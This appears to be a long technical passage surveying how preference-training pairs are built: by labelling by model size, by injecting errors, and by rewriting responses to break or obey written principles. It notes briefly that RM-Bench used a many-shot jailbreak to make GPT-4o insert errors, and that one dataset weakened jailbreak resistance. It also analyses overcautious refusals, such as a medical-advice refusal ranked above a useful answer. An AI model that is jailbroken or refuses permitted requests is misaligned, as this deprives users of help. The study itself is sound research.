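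On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen 2.5 3B gets 77.7 percent right and the 1.5B model gets 66.2 percent. So the larger model is right and the smaller one wrong on between 11.5 and 33.8 percent of the problems. On the rest, both are right, both are wrong, or only the smaller model is right. If GPT-4o agreed with the label on around 80 percent of maths prompts, it must often have preferred the larger model's response for something other than the final answer.

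The examples that Geng and colleagues picked out by hand fit this:

- In a problem about leftover cupcakes, the 3B model correctly answers 4 and the 1.5B model answers 6.
- Asked whether "thrifty" is the right word for someone who haggled over a used car, both models correctly say "Yes", but the 3B model adds an explanation.
- Asked when humans first settled the world, the 3B model gives dates for several regions, and the 1.5B model gives a short, confused answer about the formation of the solar system. The chosen response is clearly better, though it places the Levant in Europe.

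Only the cupcake pair has a right and a wrong answer. The used car prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", so the two responses in that pair would be equally good to a user who had written it.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues next made 21 datasets, one for every pairing of the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and they used the difference between two models' average ratings as the quality gap. The trained model's performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, even though its labels came from a judge.

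The quality of the chosen response mattered much less. Once the model that wrote it was about as good as the model being trained, using a better one helped little more. Training a model to prefer the 3B model's responses to a weaker model's helped more than training it to imitate the 72B model's responses. Qwen 1.5B was too weak to fit this pattern, and pairs that included its responses helped less than the gap between the two responses would predict.

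Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it was at the start. Both datasets used the 72B model's response as chosen, with the 32B model's response as rejected in one and the 14B model's in the other. Geng and colleagues observed that DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these runs. Their explanation is that both were far better than anything the 8B model would write, so the model learned to avoid good answers. This is plausible but incomplete, because the pairs with 32B over 14B should have had the same problem and didn't make the model worse. A developer can't assume that responses from two excellent models make a good training pair, even if the larger model's response really is better.

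The benefit of a wide gap also seems to level off on some tasks but not others. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of worked solutions to maths problems. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote all the rejected solutions, and various models with up to 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones. Maths scores hardly changed as the models writing the chosen solutions improved, but scores in science and programming, which the pairs didn't cover, kept rising.

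They also found that the size heuristic could replace an answer check. Pairs that ranked a 7B model's solutions above a 3B model's gave about the same improvement as pairs that ranked correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, above its incorrect ones. But imitating the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to explain. They took correct and incorrect solutions from a single 4B model and paired them as chosen and rejected responses in all four possible ways. Training on these pairs raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0, and the score rose even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But in this experiment only the final answer determined the label,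 so there is no reason to expect the chosen solution in a wrong-over-right pair to be better reasoned. Part of the gain may instead come from preference training on such texts, whatever the labels. Geng and colleagues' reversed control is evidence against this, since reversing the labels there made the model worse.

### Tasks on which the larger model is worse

A larger model can be worse at particular things, which the size heuristic misses because it treats a model as better or worse overall. The benchmark results of Geng and colleagues contain two examples.

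On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 14.1 and the 0.5B model 25.3. If the prompts in a preference dataset were like those in DROP, ranking the 1.5B model's response as better would produce more wrong labels than right ones. The 8B model trained on pairs ranked this way showed no visible harm, perhaps because few of its training prompts resembled DROP. Its score on the test went from 61.2 to 61.8.

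The example from safety had larger consequences. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. Averaged over three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 71.1, so the smaller model was clearly safer. Geng and colleagues' best dataset labels the 3B model's responses as better. After training on that dataset, the model's average on the same tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7, and its score on one of them fell from 87.7 to 62.3.

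Geng and colleagues conjecture that the training passed on the difference between Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B. The other datasets partly support this. Qwen 1.5B is more resistant than Qwen 0.5B, and training that preferred the larger model's responses lowered resistance by less than a point. But Llama 3.2 3B is also more resistant than Llama 3.2 1B, and resistance still fell from 90.1 to 82.0 with that pair. It fell to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data, which GPT-4o had judged. Something common to all these datasets, probably the prompts, seems to weaken resistance too. Qwen 3B is less resistant than Qwen 1.5B, which may have made the drop larger with that pair.

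A developer who looked only at the average over 11 benchmarks, none of which tests safety, would have picked this dataset as the best.

### How OLMo 3 used both kinds of label

The gap between the two models is much wider in *Olmo 3* (2025). For Think, the version of OLMo 3 that writes out long reasoning before it answers, the developers collected 200,000 prompts and had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on ten benchmarks, and Qwen3 0.6B averages 35.1. The developers filtered the chosen responses by topic and for claims to be another company's model, but they didn't filter the rejected ones, since an incorrect rejected response might still give a useful contrast.

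Think's developers chose the size heuristic partly out of necessity. A judge works best with responses from a varied pool of models, and few openly available models at the time showed their reasoning. Imitation had also stopped working. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average score of an early 7B version of Think from 70.3 to 64.5. Training that early version instead to prefer the same responses over Qwen3 0.6B's raised its average to 72.9. Most of the gain was in mathematics, programming and logic, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

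For Instruct, the developers also wanted labels from a judge. They first updated the previous OLMo model's pipeline with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and better models to write the responses, but the new data did no better than the old. They suspect that the new models were all so capable that the best response to a prompt was hardly better than the others. So they made sure that at least one response to each prompt came from a weak model, and used the worst response as the rejected one. The averages below are over nine benchmarks.

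| Preference data for the 7B Instruct model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs from the previous OLMo model | 55.5 |
| Updated judged pairs | 55.4 |
| … with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| … and the worst response as rejected | 57.4 |
| Size heuristic alone | 57.6 |
| Size heuristic and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Once the judged pairs had a wide enough gap, they were as good as the size-labelled ones, and a mixture of the two was better than either. The developers take this to mean that a model learns different things from the two kinds of label. The scores on individual tests partly support this, since the size-labelled pairs were much better for mathematics (79.1 against 72.6) and the judged ones for following instructions (82.3 against 78.6). But about 70 percent of the mixture's advantage over the size heuristic alone comes from one benchmark,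 BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Without that rise, the mixture would lead by about one point.

The final dataset for Instruct has about 260,000 prompts. It includes 10,000 longer conversations in which the two responses differ only in the last turn. Some of these pairs rank GPT-4o above GPT-3.5, which extends the heuristic from larger models to newer ones.

### The length filter

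Qwen3 32B tends to write longer responses than Qwen3 0.6B. In a fifth of the size-labelled pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one (a token is a word or part of a word), and the gap was almost as large in the judged pairs. Models trained on these pairs became wordy, so for the chat prompts and the longer conversations, the OLMo developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

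The filter lowered scores somewhat on mathematics tests, where long answers help, but the more concise model almost always came out ahead in the developers' informal trials. It also did better after the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which limited the 7B model's responses to 8,000 tokens. The developers think a concise model made better use of that space.

Larger models do not always write more. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected responses were longer on average. When Qwen 3B's responses were chosen over Qwen 1.5B's, the rejected ones averaged 777 tokens and the chosen ones 709, possibly because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A developer has to measure the lengths for each pair of models before deciding what to filter.

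### SmolLM3 and later models

SmolLM3, a small open model that Hugging Face released in 2025, seems to have used the same two generators as OLMo 3. According to besthub.dev's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of Hugging Face's own account of the training (*The Smol Training Playbook*, 2025), the developers marked responses from Qwen3 32B as preferred and those from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. The summary also mentions a separate reward model that scored several candidate responses per prompt, so some labels may not have depended on model size alone.

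*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that preference training raised SmolLM3's scores on instruction-following tests such as IFEval by 15 to 20 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in OLMo 3's IFEval score after training on pairs labelled by model size. The two projects differed in many ways, including the loss, since SmolLM3 used a relative of DPO called anchored preference optimization. SmolLM3 may also have had more room to improve, because OLMo 3 Think already scored close to 80 on IFEval before its preference training.

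The method carried over to OLMo 3.1 Think, which was made by running reinforcement learning for longer on the 32B Think model and so builds on the same preference pairs. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, July 2026) presented delta learning as an example of academic work carried over into open models.

Success with OLMo 3 doesn't guarantee success with other models. Curci and colleagues trained six other models on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and the models did worse than when trained on judged pairs from many models. The reasons had more to do with style than with wrong labels. They also point out that size is a guide to quality only within a model family. Gemma 2 2B clearly outperforms Qwen1.5 4B, which has twice as many parameters.

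### When the model writes better than its source

In SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues in 2024, the rejected responses come from the model being trained. The method starts with a model that has already been through SFT and reuses its SFT data. The model answers each prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response, while the answer in the dataset becomes the chosen one. After a round of training with a loss like DPO's, the improved model writes new rejected responses and the process repeats.

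Ranking the model's answer as worse assumes that the source of the SFT data writes better than the model. In the main experiments, that source was ChatGPT, although people usually describe it as human. The model in training had 7 billion parameters, so the assumption was quite safe. It becomes less safe as the model improves with each successful round, and a strong model may write better than its source from the beginning.

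The loss shows what happens then. At the start of a round the model and the reference are identical, so both responses in every pair have a score of zero. The average update then points in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{source}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one and raising some means lowering others. Only the first average is left, and it is the direction of ordinary SFT on the source's answers. Quality appears nowhere in it. A model that writes better than its source therefore gets pulled back towards the source, just as a worse model gets pulled up.

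If the model is as good as the source but has a different style, every pair may be a tie in quality, and the training still teaches the model the source's style. The average update becomes zero only when the two write in exactly the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to this point, and they acknowledge that a fixed source limits how well the model can perform.

Geng and colleagues' reversed control comes close to directly testing a source that is worse than the model. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the rejected responses and the weaker 3B model wrote the chosen ones, and the average fell by 0.7 points. The damage was modest after one round on 50,000 prompts, but their experiment with bold sections shows that it can go further. A model that wrote 5.9 sections was trained to prefer two sections to three and ended up at 1.1, fewer than in either response.

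SPIN has some protection against this kind of overshooting because the model writes new responses in every round. If the model becomes worse than the source, the source's answers are again the better ones, and the next round improves the model. Pairs from two fixed generators don't provide this correction. Even in SPIN, though, new responses can only bring the model back to the source's level, so a developer who wants to go beyond it has to stop marking the source's answer as chosen once the model's own answers are better.

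## Is an injected error always an error, and does it resemble a natural one?

Instead of relying on a worse writer, a developer can put a mistake into a good response. The two responses then differ only in the edit, so the label is right whenever the edit makes the response worse. It usually does, although some edits change nothing that matters. A more serious weakness is that injected errors are often unlike the ones people and models make by accident. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model to find bugs in code. It found nearly all the injected bugs but only about a third of the real ones.

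### Ways of putting an error in

The simplest way is a fixed rule that a program can apply. FactCC, a 2020 system for checking whether a summary agrees with its article, learned from errors of this kind. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, illustrate its rules with a sentence saying that Apple "has been accused" of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0:

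- Swap a name: "iPad" becomes "iPhone".
- Swap a number: "3.0" becomes "10".
- Swap a pronoun: "its" becomes "her".
- Negate the sentence: "has been accused" becomes "has not been accused".
- Add noise: "has been" becomes "has has been".

The exact location of each change is known, so the program can label single words as well as whole summaries. The last rule is weaker than the others because a repeated "has" is clumsy but doesn't change the facts.

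Another way is to ask a language model to introduce the error. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics with a method called RISE, which prompts a model to change a number, delete a term or swap two terms in one step of a solution so that the calculation goes wrong. Most of the prompts include "Do not state that errors have been made", which guards against the kind of disclaimer that spoiled many of the fallacies in DeflectBench.

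In program code, He and colleagues used three edits: replacing a variable with another from the same function, changing an operator (such as "equal" to "not equal"), or swapping two arguments in a function call. A program chose the places at random. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI instead paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explain each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

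Goyal and Durrett also tested a less direct method. A model writes paraphrases of a summary, and the tenth-best becomes the bad example because low-ranked paraphrases are more likely to contain mistakes. Nobody inserts an error, so the label is again based on an average, and a particular paraphrase labeled bad may contain no mistake.

### One solution, three edits

Suppose a shop has 5 boxes of 12 eggs. Six eggs break, and the shop packs the rest into cartons of 6. How many cartons does it fill? The table shows a correct solution and three edited versions of it.

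| Step | Original | Wrong number in step 2 | Terms swapped in step 1 | Wrong number in step 1, corrected in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 12 × 5 = 60 | 5 × 12 = 62 |
| 2 | 60 − 6 = 54 | 60 − 6 = 48 | 60 − 6 = 54 | 62 − 6 = 56 |
| 3 | 54 ÷ 6 = 9 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 54 ÷ 6 = 9 | 56 eggs don't fill whole cartons. 5 × 12 is really 60, so 54 eggs remain, and 54 ÷ 6 = 9. |
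| Answer | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The wrong number in step 2 leads to a wrong answer, so the original is clearly better, as the developer intended. The answer is wrong only because step 3 uses the new number. If the developer had changed step 2 and copied step 3 unchanged, the solution would contradict itself but still end with the right answer.

Step 1 is a multiplication, so swapping its terms doesn't change the result, and the pair is a tie. The same instruction would have caused an error in step 2, which is a subtraction.

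The corrected solution is harder to classify. If only the final answer counts, this pair is a tie too. If the steps count, the original is better because it has no false start. But a developer may want a model to go back and look for the mistake when 56 eggs don't divide evenly into cartons of 6. Training on this pair could discourage that.

### How often an edit does no harm

Software testers have long had to deal with edits that don't change a program's behavior. They check how good their tests are by making small changes to a program and seeing whether any test fails. They call each altered program a mutant, and a mutant is equivalent if it behaves exactly like the original. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in ones and continues while the count is below 10 runs the same number of times if the condition is changed to "not equal to 10".

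*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) examined changes made by people in Code Defenders, a game in which players alter programs and write tests to catch each other's changes. Up to 13 percent of the changes were equivalent, meaning they did not affect how the program behaved. Some players had made equivalent changes on purpose, so the rate of accidental ones must be lower. People identified equivalent changes wrongly in almost two-thirds of cases, while an automated check called TCE+ could find a substantial share of them. A developer who injects bugs into code should therefore not count on a reader to spot the harmless ones.

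Whether a mutant counts as equivalent also depends on whether one compares the program's internal state or its output. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool that tries to detect equivalent mutants. When the researchers checked this detection by hand on a random sample, they used the weak standard, under which a mutant differs from the original as soon as it changes the program's internal state. Under the strong standard, the change must also reach the output. The egg solution with 62 in its first step differs from the original by the weak standard but not by the strong one, since both solutions end with 9. Labels for single steps correspond to the weak standard, and checks of the final answer correspond to the strong one.

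For written solutions, the best figures come from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to mathematics problems to introduce particular kinds of error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 items. They found that more than 98 percent of those differed from the original, and that the change was right for its purpose in more than 92 percent.

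Up to 8 percent of the solutions therefore failed. To pass, a solution had to be wrong, contain the intended type of error, and look like one that could really occur. A solution with an obvious mistake of the wrong type would also have failed, so the share of solutions without any error may be well below 8 percent.

About a quarter of the items are meant to contain redundant or circular steps, not false statements. Song and colleagues count these steps as flaws because they waste computation. In a preference pair, such an edit would make the solution worse only to someone who values brevity.

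One published item shows that an edit can make a solution worse and still produce wrong labels for its steps. The task is to compute

$$\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right)$$

The solution correctly reduces the problem to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$. It then tries the formula for the sum of two sines, remarks that this doesn't help, and gives the right answer, 1/8. PRMBench marks eight steps in a row as wrong. One states the sum formula, which is correct. Another remarks, also correctly, that the formula doesn't help, and the last contains the right answer. The first false statement doesn't come until the fifth of the eight steps, which replaces $\sin\frac{\pi}{4}$ with 1. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking accepted the sum formula, PRMBench counted this as a mistake.

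If the original and this edited version were used as a preference pair, the label would be right, because the edit adds a pointless detour that contains a miscalculation. Only the finer labels are a problem, because they assume that everything inside the edited stretch is false.

### What people had to throw out of RM-Bench

Injecting a factual error into an ordinary chat answer seems to fail more often. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for the chat questions in *RM-Bench*, their test of reward models. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then got it to add a factual error with a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of the unwanted behaviour. People checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained the error, and they dropped the question if either check failed.

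Of the 519 questions in Liu and colleagues' paper, 183 survived according to the text and 129 according to one of the tables, so about 65 or 75 percent failed. The paper doesn't separate mistakes in the original answers from failed injections, so this figure is only an upper limit on how often the injection failed. Even so, it is a reason to check such pairs before using them. A changed number in a calculation is usually wrong, but a changed phrase in an explanation may just be another acceptable wording.

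The successful edits can be very small. In one example, the correct answer gives Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the edited answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 points and the edited one 4.47. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the edited answer raised its score to 4.66.

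RM-Bench tests for this by writing every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model with the best average in October 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer 74.7 percent of the time when both answers had the same style. That fell to 46.6 percent, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

Those averages cover four areas, and only the chat questions have planted errors. In mathematics and programming, the rejected responses are GPT-4o's own attempts that failed a check against a known answer or a set of program tests. Skywork's model averaged 69.5 percent on chat, 60.6 on mathematics and 54.5 on programming. The natural errors may have been harder to spot than the planted ones, but the tasks also differ, so this comparison can't show whether planted errors are realistic.

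### Bugs that programmers really make

He and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a detector on Python functions, half of them with a randomly injected bug, and it was almost perfect on new functions made in the same way. They then replaced the injected bugs in the test with real bugs of the same type, such as a wrong variable, which they found by searching the history of public projects for fixes. Recall, the share of bugs that the detector finds, fell by 56 percentage points. The detector had learned from random confusions, and programmers don't confuse variables at random.

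When the researchers added a realistic amount of correct code to the test, precision (the share of warnings that are right) fell to 3 percent. This drop has less to do with how realistic the bugs were than with how rare they were. The test set for wrong variables had 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. The reported results imply that the detector raised a false alarm on about 5 percent of the correct functions, so false alarms far outnumbered correct warnings. With equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, about 87 percent of its warnings would have been right. A preference pair always contains one better response and one worse one, so the loss of recall is more relevant to preference data.

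He and colleagues improved the detector by training it in two phases, first on injected bugs and then on a few hundred real bugs mixed with a large amount of correct code. The table compares this with other ways of using the data. All figures are percentages on real bugs.

| Training data | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
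| Injected bugs only | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Injected and real bugs mixed | 5.7 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 41.6 |
| Injected bugs, then more injected bugs among correct code | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs among correct code | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the bugs in the second phase were real. Real bugs raised both precision and recall, and for wrong operators recall rose from 5.9 to 44.0 percent. The injected bugs were still useful, because without them the detector for wrong variables never reported a bug, since 626 real examples were too few to learn from.

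Choosing the bugs more cleverly helped less. BugLab, an earlier system, trains a model to select bugs while a detector learns to find them. Using its bugs instead of random ones raised another detector's recall on functions with a real wrong variable from 36.3 to 50.6 percent. But that detector still correctly located about 15 percent of the bugs, so it flagged more functions without finding more of the mistakes.

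### Errors in summaries

Goyal and Durrett found a similar gap with FactCC's rules. They trained three kinds of detector to decide whether a summary agrees with its article, and tested them on natural errors from two news datasets. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as its summary, so its summaries are much freer. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three detectors, where guessing scores 50.

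| Training data | New errors made the same way | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 94.3–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91.2–97.9 | 64.4–72.1 | 51.6–54.2 |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | – | 55.9 at best | 65.6–78.7 |

On XSum, detectors trained on tens of thousands of constructed examples learned almost nothing useful, while those trained on 2,000 human labels did far better. Goyal and Durrett attribute the difference to the type of error. About 60 percent of the errors that a leading summarization model made on XSum added information that wasn't in the article, and training on swapped pronouns or numbers doesn't prepare a detector to catch such additions.

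Mislabeled training examples are probably a second reason for the XSum result. FactCC's method treats the dataset's own summaries as correct, but according to earlier research that Goyal and Durrett cite, about 75 percent of XSum's summaries contain unsupported information. The detectors were therefore trained on many invented details labeled "correct". CNN/Daily Mail has more reliable summaries, so it gives a fairer test of the edits. Accuracy there fell from about 95 percent to about 75, which is a large drop but leaves a usable detector.

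Detectors trained on natural errors don't transfer everywhere either. Those trained on human-labelled XSum summaries reached only 55.9 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, well below those trained on FactCC's edits. Within XSum, though, a detector trained on the errors of some summarization models worked about as well on the errors of another model. Transfer depended on whether the errors came from the same kind of task.

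### OpenAI's inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They tested it on inserted bugs held out of training and on natural bugs in ChatGPT's code that a human rater had already pointed out. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Part of that difference comes from selection, since natural bugs were included only if someone had noticed them.

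Some of what CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs carried over to natural ones. On natural bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time, and it did better than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But its advantage over the regular ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. McAleese and colleagues call the difference between inserted and natural bugs a key limitation, and suggest training models to insert bugs closer to a model's own mistakes.

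Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when nobody had told them what the bug was. This is a reason to use injected errors even if they aren't realistic, since people can judge the rest more consistently when they know what the mistake is and where it is.

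The critic was less useful in another test with natural errors. Contractors saw two of ChatGPT's solutions to a hard programming problem, one that worked and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. These errors came from problems that ChatGPT could solve only after many attempts, so they may have been too hard for the critic.

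### Step scores and whole solutions

PRMBench gives indirect evidence on whether injected errors in mathematics resemble natural ones. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each choose the best of eight model-written solutions with no injected errors. The reward models that were better at finding injected errors were no better at choosing a correct solution, with an average rank correlation of −0.05. Song and colleagues conclude that process reward models overlook bad steps in solutions with a right answer.

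It could also mean that skill with injected errors does not predict skill with natural ones well. The evidence is too weak to decide, because the seven models' average accuracies at choosing solutions ranged only from 72.7 to 75.1 percent. With so little variation, any correlation would be hard to detect.

A process reward model can also learn from a model's own mistakes. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark organised by patterns of reasoning, cites two earlier methods of labelling steps. People can mark the steps by hand, or a program can estimate how good a step is by Monte Carlo sampling, which means continuing the solution from that step many times and counting how often it ends with the right answer. Both methods avoid the question of whether the errors are realistic, but they take more work than inserting an error at a position the developer already knows.

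### Preference training with RISE

RISE tests whether preference training on injected errors helps a language model avoid making errors, which is a different task from detecting them. Xu, Yu and colleagues had a model write five solutions to each of about 9,000 mathematics problems and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The same model then edited steps of the correct solution, changing about ten tokens in each. The original step became the chosen response and the edited step the rejected one, both following the same earlier steps. The rejected response ends with the edited step, so no later step can correct the error.

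When the chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical, DPO can lower the probability of the chosen step along with that of the rejected one. Xu, Yu and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that raises the probability of the correct text whenever it falls below its starting value. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2-7B solved on two tests after different kinds of training.

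| Training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| DPO on its own correct and incorrect solutions | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| DPO on edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| RISE (both kinds of pair) | 88.4 | 59.9 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |

Edited steps worked about as well as the model's natural mistakes, and the two together worked slightly better. But imitating the correct solutions alone raised the MATH score to 59.1, so most of the gain on that test didn't require a rejected response. The argument for RISE is stronger outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming test, imitation lowered the score from 43.9 to 31.1, while RISE raised it to 47.5 and ordinary DPO raised it to 45.1.

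The researchers chose the edits to resemble natural errors. GPT-4o classified Qwen2-7B's mistakes on MATH, and about three-quarters were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. After RISE, the model made fewer wrong substitutions and left out fewer terms, while ordinary DPO reduced neither error. But choosing the edits this carefully hardly affected the overall scores. A prompt that asked only for "an error" gave 88.3 on GSM8K and 59.7 on MATH.

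Xu, Yu and colleagues didn't measure how many edits actually introduced errors. They argue that even small models can "almost certainly inject errors" into mathematics, because any change to a number or symbol breaks the calculation. The swap from 5 × 12 to 12 × 5 is a counterexample. They also used every step of solutions with correct answers without checking each one, so an edit may occasionally have fixed a mistake. The results suggest that such cases were too rare to ruin the training, but don't show how rare they were.

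RISE did not improve results on the hardest problems. On the 30-question AIME 2024 competition, Qwen2-72B solved four questions both before and after training, and Llama-3.1-70B solved seven both times. Xu, Yu and colleagues think the models failed there for reasons other than small slips, which are the only errors the edited steps contain.

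## Does breaking a written principle make a response worse?

Instead of injecting an error, which makes a response false, a developer can make the response break a rule of conduct, such as treating the user with respect or not helping with crime. This usually makes the response worse on the kind of prompt the rule is meant for, but on other prompts it may change nothing or even improve the response. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, applied explicit rules to pairs of responses, mostly from harmless prompts. The response written under an extremely cautious instruction was worse in 346 pairs and better in 75.

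### Violations and revisions

In this setting, a constitution is a written list of principles for a model's conduct. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A developer can make pairs from such a list in two directions:

- Violation: a model rewrites a good response so that it breaks a principle, and the rewrite becomes the rejected response. The rude answer about the egg is an example.
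- Revision: a model rewrites a response so that it obeys a principle, and the rewrite becomes the chosen response.

Both directions work only if the response that obeys the principle is better. Revision also requires that the original break the principle. If the original already obeys it, the rewriter has nothing to fix, and the rewrite is either equally good or worse. RLCD's harmlessness prompts rely on the same idea, but the model writes both replies from scratch.

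### From revisions to preference pairs

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, the user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then had the model criticise and rewrite its response. The new version calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time.

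Bai and colleagues scored the responses with reward models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell, while scores from a reward model trained on both kinds of label rose. So on these prompts, the revision is better on average unless only helpfulness counts. The averages don't show how many individual revisions were worse than the original. When they read samples, Bai and colleagues found that the first revision removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious. A developer who ranked the fourth revision above the third would probably get many more ties than one who ranked the first above the original.

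Constitutional AI never used these pairs for preference training. It used the revisions as examples for SFT. For the next stage, the researchers sampled two new responses from the resulting model, and the preference labels came from another model that judged which response was better under a principle. Training went much better when the researchers kept the judge's probability for each response than when they recorded only the winner. Ranking every revision above its original provides no such probability.

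Open projects later paired the revised responses with the initial ones. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* gives a recipe based on Anthropic's provocative prompts and encourages developers to write their own principles. Its examples include a constitution that imitates Grok, xAI's assistant. The LessWrong post *contextual constitutional ai* follows this recipe and uses the pairs from about 3,000 such prompts for DPO.

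The post's description reverses the labels, with the initial response as the preferred one. This is presumably a writing mistake, but the same mistake in the code would reverse all of those pairs. A developer would have to deliberately check some of the pairs to notice it.

### A question about painkillers

Suppose a constitution contains the principle "Do not give medical advice; refer the user to a doctor." A user asks whether an adult can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together. There are two responses:

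- "Yes, most adults can. Keep to the dose on each packet, and ask a pharmacist first if you are pregnant, take other medicines, or have had a stomach ulcer or kidney problems."
- "I can't advise you about medicines. Please speak to a doctor."

The first response is better than the second, even though only the second obeys the principle, because the first answers the question and tells the user who needs to be careful. If the model revises the first response into the second, the refusal becomes the chosen response. The pair is also reversed if the model starts from the refusal and rewrites it to break the principle, because the useful answer becomes the rejected response. A principle such as "mention the risks that matter and say who should seek advice" would have given the right label.

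A principle may also be irrelevant to the prompt, as a principle about privacy is to the question about boiling an egg. A revision might leave the answer "six minutes" unchanged, which makes a tie, or make it worse by adding a pointless warning about personal data. A rewriter told to violate the principle would have to invent a disclosure, such as "Six minutes, which is how long your neighbour at number 12 boils hers." The label on that pair would be correct, but a model would learn little from it about real requests for private information.

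Drawing principles at random was fairly safe for Bai and colleagues because many of their principles address harm in general and the prompts they revised were all provocations. Random draws are riskier on ordinary questions. One remedy is to match principles to prompts, which the LessWrong post begins to do by sorting the 16 principles under 13 keywords.

Even when the principle fits, the rewriter may not do what the developer asked. It can refuse to write a violation, as Claude and GPT-5.5 often did with fallacies in DeflectBench, and a good refusal may then be labeled as the rejected response. Rewrites meant to improve a response can also go wrong. Bai and colleagues found that the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. The model also sometimes wrote a criticism instead of a revision, so they added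 worked examples to the prompt. In a revision pair, such a criticism would become the chosen response.

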